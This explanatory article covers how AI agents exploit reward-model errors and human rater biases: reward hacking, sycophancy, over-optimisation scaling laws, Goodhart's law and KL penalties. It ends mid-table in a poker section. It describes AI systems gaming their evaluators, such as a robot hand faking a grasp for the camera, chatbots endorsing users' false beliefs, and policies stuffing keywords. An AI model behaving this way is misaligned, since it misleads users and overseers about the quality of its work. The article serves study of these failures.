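# How AI agents exploit human biases and the errors of reward models

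## What does it mean for an agent to exploit a bias or a blind spot?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent (the program that acts) tries out behaviours, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the score, so designers get it from paid judges, users' reactions, or a second program trained to predict what people will approve of. All of these evaluators make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are regular enough that an agent can learn to use them. An agent exploits its evaluator when it gets its score through such mistakes instead of by doing what its designers wanted.

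An early case is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team trained to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip that looked closer to the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene and could not tell the difference, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Most systems that learn from human judgments today write text, but this case is simple enough to show each part of the mechanism.

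The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it was a real grip on the object. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the agent learns to maximise in place of the intended goal. Here it was the evaluators' predicted approval. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions or answers, which assigns a probability to each. A *reward model* is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. It then serves as the proxy.

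A *cognitive bias* is a systematic, predictable departure of human judgment from accuracy or from the person's own aims, such as a readiness to believe whoever sounds confident. A *blind spot* is a kind of input that a reward model scores wrongly, because of its training data or because the score depends on information it doesn't receive. The people who judged the robot hand were not biased in the psychologist's sense, since that camera angle would have misled almost anyone. But an agent could still exploit their error because it was regular, which is what makes any error exploitable.

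Researchers usually call such cases reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, defines it as improving a measured objective through omissions or artifacts rather than through the intended outcome. The term also covers cases where an agent exploits flawed tests rather than flawed judgment, such as when a coding agent writes a program only to pass the visible tests.

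### How an agent learns from human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model or against direct human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes the robot hand research, gave the method its modern form. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied it to language models. For a chatbot, RLHF has four steps.

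The designers start with a language model that already writes fluently, usually after some training on answers written by people. They give it a prompt and sample several answers.

People then compare the answers. Ziegler and colleagues asked them to pick the best of four. Labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Designers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to score single answers consistently.

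In the third step the comparisons train the reward model, which gives every answer a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score leaves every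 prediction the same. A score therefore has meaning only as a measure of how well an answer would do against other answers with the people who did the comparing.

The formula works well when raters are careless but badly when they are biased. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so they cancel out over many comparisons. But if many raters share a liking for confident or flattering answers, it raises r_A, and no one can tell from the resulting number how much of it reflects quality and how much reflects confidence or flattery.

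Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. With no restraint the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads as nonsense, so designers subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy away from a reference policy, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reference is normally the model as it stood before this step. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training maximises the average of

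R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy.

An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy receives a penalty of 2.3β. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 when they trained a model to summarise news articles, so the penalty for a tenfold increase was 0.23 points, on a scale where the scores of the original model's answers had a standard deviation of 1. If the reward model overrates an answer by half a standard deviation, the answer gains 0.5 points, more than twice the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on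 which the reward model's scores are valid, which is why the InstructGPT team used it against over-optimisation, where further training raises the proxy score but makes the policy worse at the intended goal. It limits how far the policy can move towards overrated answers, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

RLHF with a reward model is no longer the default for every task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) describes a move towards rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests. It argues that reward models built on human preferences remain valuable for tasks like counselling and creative writing, where a program can't check quality and nobody can write down everything that matters.

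### Opponents, raters and users, reward models

An agent may exploit the judgment of someone it plays against, someone whose approval it needs, or a model of such a person.

An *opponent*'s choices affect how well the agent does, even though the opponent doesn't score it. For example, a poker program gains by bluffing more often against a player who folds too readily. An agent that bargains with people, as Meta's Cicero did in the board game Diplomacy, can also profit from their weaknesses. The designers of a poker program may want it to exploit its opponents' weaknesses. Doing so conflicts with the intended goal only if they wanted something besides winning, such as sound play or honest dealing.

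When a *rater* (someone paid to judge the agent's answers) or a *user* (someone the agent serves) evaluates the agent, their approval is the score. A chatbot exploits them when it endorses a false claim because agreement earns better ratings. This is called *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy.

A reward model stands in for the rater and can be wrong in ways that no rater would be. In one experiment by Baldo and colleagues, a policy trained against a reward model for short stories put the word "galactic" into almost every story, regardless of the prompt. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, has a category for such tricks called "output style gaming", which includes keyword density, formatting and length.

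A reward model normally scores far more of a policy's answers than people do. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human comparisons for each of their largest summarisation runs, while the policy produced about two million answers for the reward model to score. In this setup, even the human raters' biases can affect the policy only through the reward model.

### Why exploitation differs from ordinary error

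Most of an agent's mistakes are not exploits. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle because its training text had the wrong year, training does not select for the mistake, and tends to remove it if raters notice. An exploit may also begin as an accident, but it scores well, so the next update makes it a little more likely. It keeps becoming more common as long as it raises the score. This can happen without any intention, and whether the result counts as deception depends on the definition.

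Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make this distinction when they measure sycophancy. They count a false answer as sycophantic only when the prompt signals that the user holds the false belief. They exclude wrong answers that a model would give without that signal, because those are failures of competence.

Their experiment then tests whether the behaviour follows the reward. They took factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Next they drew N answers from an ordinary instruction-following model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, agreement with the false belief became more common on prompts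 where the reward model gave endorsing answers higher scores, and less common where it gave correcting answers higher scores. If the model agreed only because it lacked knowledge, agreement would not rise and fall with the reward in this way.

Baldo and colleagues tracked the same growth during training. They trained a language model for 200 steps as a counsellor, against a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward model's score kept climbing, while the policy's score on an outside test of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. In the story-writing experiment, the outside score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. The fault is the repetition across replies. A reward model that scores replies one at a time will hardly detect it, because nothing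 is wrong with a single reply that begins with "Okay". The outside tests only estimate quality, and other researchers cannot repeat the counselling experiment because its data and reward model are private. Still, exploitation would be expected to raise the proxy score while an independent measure falls, and random error would not. The result is also a clear example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

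An agent will not necessarily exploit an error in its evaluator. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted biases in an automated judge, including preferences for certain wording and for answers that praise themselves.

The researchers found that the policy began to exploit these two biases after a particular training step. From then on, the judge's score kept climbing while the score without the planted bias fell or levelled off. In two other settings, the policy never took up the planted bias. Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the policy produces it at least occasionally, and the researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across it in the time available.

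### The rater's error and the reward model's error

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score for two reasons. The raters may have preferred such answers, in which case the model accurately learned a mistaken preference. Or the raters would have rejected the answer, and the model predicted their judgment incorrectly.

Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models are an example of agents exploiting a bias in human raters, whose preferences the reward model had learned correctly. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries whole from the source, and 71% in their summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% of the time for Reddit. This preference was partly reasonable, because the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying,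 and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. But they also suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick substitute for checking accuracy, and concluded that the labellers had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

Shapira and colleagues make the same point mathematically. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly, and show that if raters favour agreement, as measured by a suitable average, the learned reward favours it too. On their account, sycophancy reflects the raters' preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. The robot hand is the same kind of case, because its evaluators did approve of the clips.

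The clearest early example of a reward model's own errors comes from an experiment without human labelers. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using comparisons that a program generated from the true game score, so the labels contained no human error. In one variant, they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless volleys. The labels were correct but covered only a beginner's play, so the reward model had to extrapolate to everything the agent learned to do later. Reward models can also make errors on behavior similar to their training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that current methods often learn what merely correlates with people's feedback instead of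 what causes it.

In principle, one can distinguish raters' errors from the reward model's by showing the suspect answers to the raters. If they approve, the error is theirs. The distinction matters because new comparisons help only with the reward model's errors. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons throughout training, their Pong agent performed almost as well as one trained on the real score. Ziegler and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons and refitting their reward model as their summariser improved, but the copying continued because the raters showed the same preference in the new labels as in the old ones.

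## Why does optimising a proxy lead an agent to the proxy's errors?

Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, and an overrated answer has a higher score than it deserves. An agent can therefore end up giving almost only overrated answers, even if the reward model overrates just one answer in a hundred and would pass most tests of accuracy. This can happen whether the error came from the raters or from the reward model's prediction of their judgment.

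### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark in its discussion of how to give a machine the right goals. To explain why such regularities collapse, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed at least four mechanisms in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied all four to reward models.

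*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus noise. A high score then reflects partly quality and partly luck, and anyone who selects on the score selects on both. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a simple case. If the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed, a lead of 1 point in proxy score corresponds on average to a lead in true value of

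Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

When the true value and the noise have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in true value. The average true value still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise makes training less effective than it looks but can't make it harmful. It is also the easiest kind of error to correct, because a designer who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them.

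In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the agent outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose longer answers were always better among the answers people compared. The reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy trained against it will make answers longer than is helpful. Gao and colleagues report that policies gave very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

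*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but a policy that only adds words makes its answers longer without making them more informative.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *adversarial* Goodhart as someone gaming the chosen proxy. With a reward model, the policy itself would do the gaming. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

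The regressional, extremal and causal forms can occur in an agent that has no representation of its evaluator, since they require only selection by score. Many of the raters' biases fit the causal form. For example, people who know a subject often write about it confidently, so a rater may come to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, and a policy can learn to sound confident without gaining the knowledge. The adversarial form also requires the agent's behaviour to depend on some representation of its evaluator.

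### The policy that a KL penalty produces

The RLHF objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which is the policy that training would produce if it succeeded completely. The derivation treats each prompt separately and each whole answer as a single action, a simplification that Liu and colleagues describe as common in RLHF. It also assumes that the policy can give any probability to any answer, which a real network can do only approximately.

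For one prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise the average reward after the KL penalty,

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where both sums run over all possible answers y and the probabilities must add up to 1. To find the maximum, add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0.

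Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is concave in the probabilities, so this solution is the maximum.

Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF this way and argues that tilting can amplify the errors of a reward that departs from true quality. The formula contains the reference policy, the proxy and β, but not true value, so a high score raises an answer's probability by the same factor whether the score is deserved or mistaken.

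The ratio between any two answers is especially informative, because Z cancels:

π(A) / π(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) · exp( (r_A − r_B) / β ).

The starting ratio is multiplied by an exponential function of the difference in scores. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its score. Such an answer is the extreme case of the behaviours that were too rare for training to find.

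### How a 1% behaviour takes over

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a prompt with three kinds of answer. Good answers make up 60% of what the reference policy writes and have a true value of 0.7. Mediocre answers make up 39% and have a true value of 0.3. The remaining 1% are persuasive but wrong, with a true value of 0. The proxy scores the good and mediocre answers correctly but gives the persuasive ones 1.5. The table shows the formula's results as β decreases, which means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

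| Penalty β | Good | Mediocre | Persuasive but wrong | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 68% | 30% | 2.5% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 1.05 | 0.36 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.02% | 98% | 1.48 | 0.01 | 4.42 |

Before optimisation, the persuasive answer is 60 times rarer than the good one, but it scores 0.8 points higher. It becomes the more common answer once exp(0.8/β) exceeds 60, which happens when β falls below about 0.20. Halving β squares the exponential factor, so at β = 0.1 the persuasive answer is about 50 times as common as the good one.

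Starting out rare does little to stop a behaviour from taking over. If the persuasive answer had started at one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would still have become dominant once the penalty weight β fell to about 0.09, roughly half the value needed when it started at one in a hundred.

Early training looks healthy because most of its changes are improvements. Between the reference policy and β = 0.5, the share of mediocre answers falls by 18 percentage points and the share of good ones rises by 13. This outweighs the harm from persuasive answers, even though they become six times as common. A person reading 50 answers at that stage would see about three persuasive ones, and might well like them.

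The same formula shows when the improvement stops. Differentiating the averages with respect to 1/β, which measures how hard the policy is being pushed, gives

rate of change of mean proxy reward = Var(proxy),

rate of change of mean true value = Cov(true value, proxy),

with both quantities taken over the answers that the policy currently gives. A variance is never negative, so the mean proxy reward can only rise or stay level. Mean true value rises while the covariance is positive and falls once it turns negative. Among the reference policy's answers the proxy is good, with a correlation of about 0.75 with true value. But training removes the mediocre answers, whose low scores were responsible for much of that correlation, and adds persuasive ones. The covariance reaches zero at β ≈ 0.54, and from there on further training does harm. The proxy score contains no sign of the turn.

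### Accurate on the data, wrong on the answers it selects

Distribution shift occurs when a model has to make predictions about data that differ from the data it was fitted to. The shift usually has an outside cause, such as a change in a hospital's patients, but in RLHF the reward model's own scores cause it. The designers fit the reward model to one set of answers. Training then makes answers more common if the reward model scores them highly, so the reward model has to score a different set from the one it was fitted to.

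A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on which answers it is tested on. In the example, the proxy overestimates the reference policy's answers by 0.015 points on average. At β = 0.1, it overestimates the trained policy's answers by 1.47 points, though the score it gives each answer has not changed.

Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training. If both answers in each pair came from the reference policy, only about 2% of the pairs would compare a persuasive answer with another kind. The proxy could rank all of these pairs wrongly and still agree with the true ranking on almost all the test pairs. If the wrong answers also persuaded the raters, their labels would match the proxy's scores and the test would show no error.

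Some of the shift happens even when the answers resemble the reward model's training data. If the model makes random errors and a designer keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 such answers, the model has likely overrated the one kept. The rest of the shift happens because, as training continues, the policy writes text that was rare or missing among the comparisons. The reward model then has to extrapolate, as it did in Pong once the agent no longer played like a beginner.

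### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to carefully measure how performance on the intended goal rises and falls during training on a proxy. Their models are now old, but later researchers still use their experimental design. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called its score the "gold" reward and treated it as the truth.

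They produced 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy from the GPT-3 family against each proxy while tracking the policy's gold score.

The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The policy doesn't change, but the selected answers have a KL divergence from its ordinary output of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

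In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. The coefficient a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls more slowly.

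The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still fit. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate for very small amounts of training.

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, while b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so the peak is higher and comes later. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

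The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficient a as reflecting regressional Goodhart, because noise lowers the gain from the start, and attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy leaves the region that the reward model learned. The simple regressional Goodhart described above can't produce a falling curve, so at least one other mechanism must be involved. If their interpretation is right, fresh comparisons should help with b but not with a. Assuming that both coefficients stay constant and that distances add up, they calculate that splitting the same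 training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by b·d·log k.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against the proxy score.

The main limitation is that the gold model was correct by definition, so the curves measure only how far a proxy departs from its labels. If human labels reward answers that merely look right, as happened with the robot hand, they cause a further loss that these curves don't show.

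### What later work confirmed and revised

Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. These methods have no proxy score to plot against, and the paper used the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

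Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

Their proof assumes that the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from one normal distribution. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant, and whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows neither the rewards nor which answers will be relevant. Under these assumptions no policy can gain more than

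σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. The bound holds for noise-free labels and for labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the researchers construct cases that come within a constant factor of it.

If the rule is right, comparison data has steeply diminishing returns. Where data is the limit and the gain is proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by only about 41%. The rule would also mean that designers should let the policy's distance from the reference grow only in proportion to log M. The assumption of independent rewards is strong, because it implies that learning about one answer reveals nothing about similar answers, whereas a real reward model generalises between them. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gain, and doesn't show how far the true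 reward falls after its peak.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when that proxy's labels were noisy. The results support slow, roughly logarithmic growth well in this setting, but the evidence for taking the square root of log M comes more from theory. The rule still needs testing with human labels. It also needs testing with policies changed by reinforcement learning, because these experiments optimised by selecting or reweighting sampled answers.

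### When a KL penalty fails completely

In the worked example, a strong enough penalty keeps the policy useful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this holds in general depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. The normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

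Their central theorem assumes that the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, that each action determines the next state, and that the reward depends only on the final state. Writing text satisfies the last two conditions, because each new word is added to the text so far and the reward model scores the finished answer. Under these assumptions, for any chosen reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher mean proxy reward and a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

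For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy that gives answers with rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the mean reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that gives answers with rewards above 1,000,000 one time in 100,000 also raises the mean by about 15, but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. An agent can therefore get the same mean reward with almost no penalty by giving more and more extreme answers less and less often. In the earlier formula, Z is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

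If the true value is light-tailed, it cannot rise much when the KL divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues prove that its mean approaches the reference policy's mean as the divergence shrinks to zero. A policy can therefore have a very high proxy reward and a very small penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

They also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the mean true value without bound. Independence is essential. In their counterexample, errors average zero at every level of true value but are large only for middling answers. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, so selecting for high scores does not raise the true value. The worked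 example also violates independence, because its only error is on the worst kind of answer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They also model the measure as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, they find only a weak Goodhart effect. But when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases, so selecting more strictly among those cases makes the outcome worse.

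Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for the text that the larger reward model would score highest. The best text they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might find text that raises the reward more for the same divergence, since nobody can check all possible texts.

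These results don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves, since light-tailed and independent errors would not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true value are not independent, so features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They add that their theorem shows only that catastrophic policies exist. Training may not find them, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out.

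### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a designer can almost never choose a proxy that is simpler than the goal and never conflicts with it. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

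"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. The proxy is therefore hackable, meaning that switching plans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, this can't happen with plans that simply list rooms to clean.

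That safety disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, averages 1.9 on both rewards. Switching from the first robot to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

The general theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities. Within such a set, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives all policies the same score or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.

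This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums have different weights, some small change to a policy will raise one and lower the other, and a set of this kind contains the policies before and after that change. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain policies that differ by such small changes.

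The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies. If at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, every true reward has a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to that reward. The theorem also doesn't cover infinite sets that leave out some of the small adjustments around every policy. Skalse and colleagues give one such set that allows an unhackable proxy and another that doesn't. These exceptions are unlikely to apply to language models, because training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

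Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never make the harmful switch, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan and others in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan give a more practical definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives the agent a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition as the less strict of the two.

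The proxy in the worked example is hackable from the beginning under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the policy at β = 0.2 is hacking, but the policy at β = 0.5 is not, because its true value of 0.57 is above the original 0.54. This less strict definition is closer to what a designer would call a failure, but it would pass a policy that gives persuasive wrong answers six times as often as before.

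### Small changes in reward, large changes in behaviour

The results so far concern a fixed proxy, but in practice designers retrain reward models, add new terms and patch known faults. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that even small revisions can have large effects.

The analysis covers agents that discount future rewards at a constant rate. It assumes that the sets of possible states and actions are compact, and that the reward function and the environment's response to states and actions are continuous. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length meets the conditions on states, actions and rewards.

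Under these assumptions, the value of each action changes smoothly with the reward. If each reward changes by at most ε, each optimal value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best policy is also stable if every state has exactly one best action under the current reward and all rewards close to it.

This stability fails when a finite number of actions, two or more, are tied for best in some state. An arbitrarily small change in reward can then make one of them the only best choice, and an agent that had settled on another must switch completely. Choosing randomly doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that had chosen evenly among m tied actions would move all its probability to one of them.

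Responses are likely to tie wherever a reward leaves something out. If a reward checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, sound reasoning and a lucky shortcut receive the same reward, and a slight preference for brevity could decide between them. Xu uses the same argument to explain why some models trained on human feedback moved from truthful answers to persuasive, misleading ones. Much of the evidence is a reinterpretation of other researchers' experiments. The propositions also describe the optimal policy for a reward, which real training only approaches.

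Xu also argues that entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping choices random, restores stability at some cost in reward. A KL penalty works in much the same way, making the policy change gradually as scores change. If two answers have equal scores and equal reference probabilities, and one score rises by 0.01, the optimal policy without a penalty gives only the higher-scoring answer. With β = 0.1, the exponential formula raises that answer's probability only from 50% to 52.5%.

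The slope becomes steep again when β is small compared with the change in score. In the three-answer example at β = 0.2, the persuasive answer makes up 6% of the policy's output if the proxy scores it at 1.0, 46% at 1.5 and 91% at 2.0. The good and mediocre answers have the same scores in all three cases, so a designer who checked a revised reward model only on those two answers would see no change.

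## How do game-playing agents take advantage of human opponents?

An agent exploits its opponent only when it gains more than a perfect opponent would have allowed. Many games reward players for hiding what they know, so a program can mislead people without exploiting their errors. For example, bluffing in poker or feinting an attack in a war game can be sound even against an opponent who never makes mistakes.

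### Bluffing against perfect and imperfect opponents

Suppose the pot in a poker hand contains 1 unit and a player with worthless cards bets 1 more. The bluff wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses the bet if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff earns on average

f · 1 − (1 − f) · 1 = 2f − 1.

It earns nothing against an opponent who folds half the time, and 0.2 against one who folds 60% of the time.

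An opponent who folds too often also changes what the player earns with good cards. Suppose the player is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, always bets the unbeatable hand, and faces an opponent whose cards lie in between. A balanced player bluffs with half of the worthless hands, so one bet in three is a bluff. Calling risks 1 to win 2, so at that rate the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. An exploiting player bluffs with every worthless hand. The table shows what the balanced and exploiting players each earn on average from one unbeatable hand and one worthless hand combined.

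| Player's strategy | Opponent folds 60% | Opponent folds 50% | Opponent never folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff with half of the worthless hands | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
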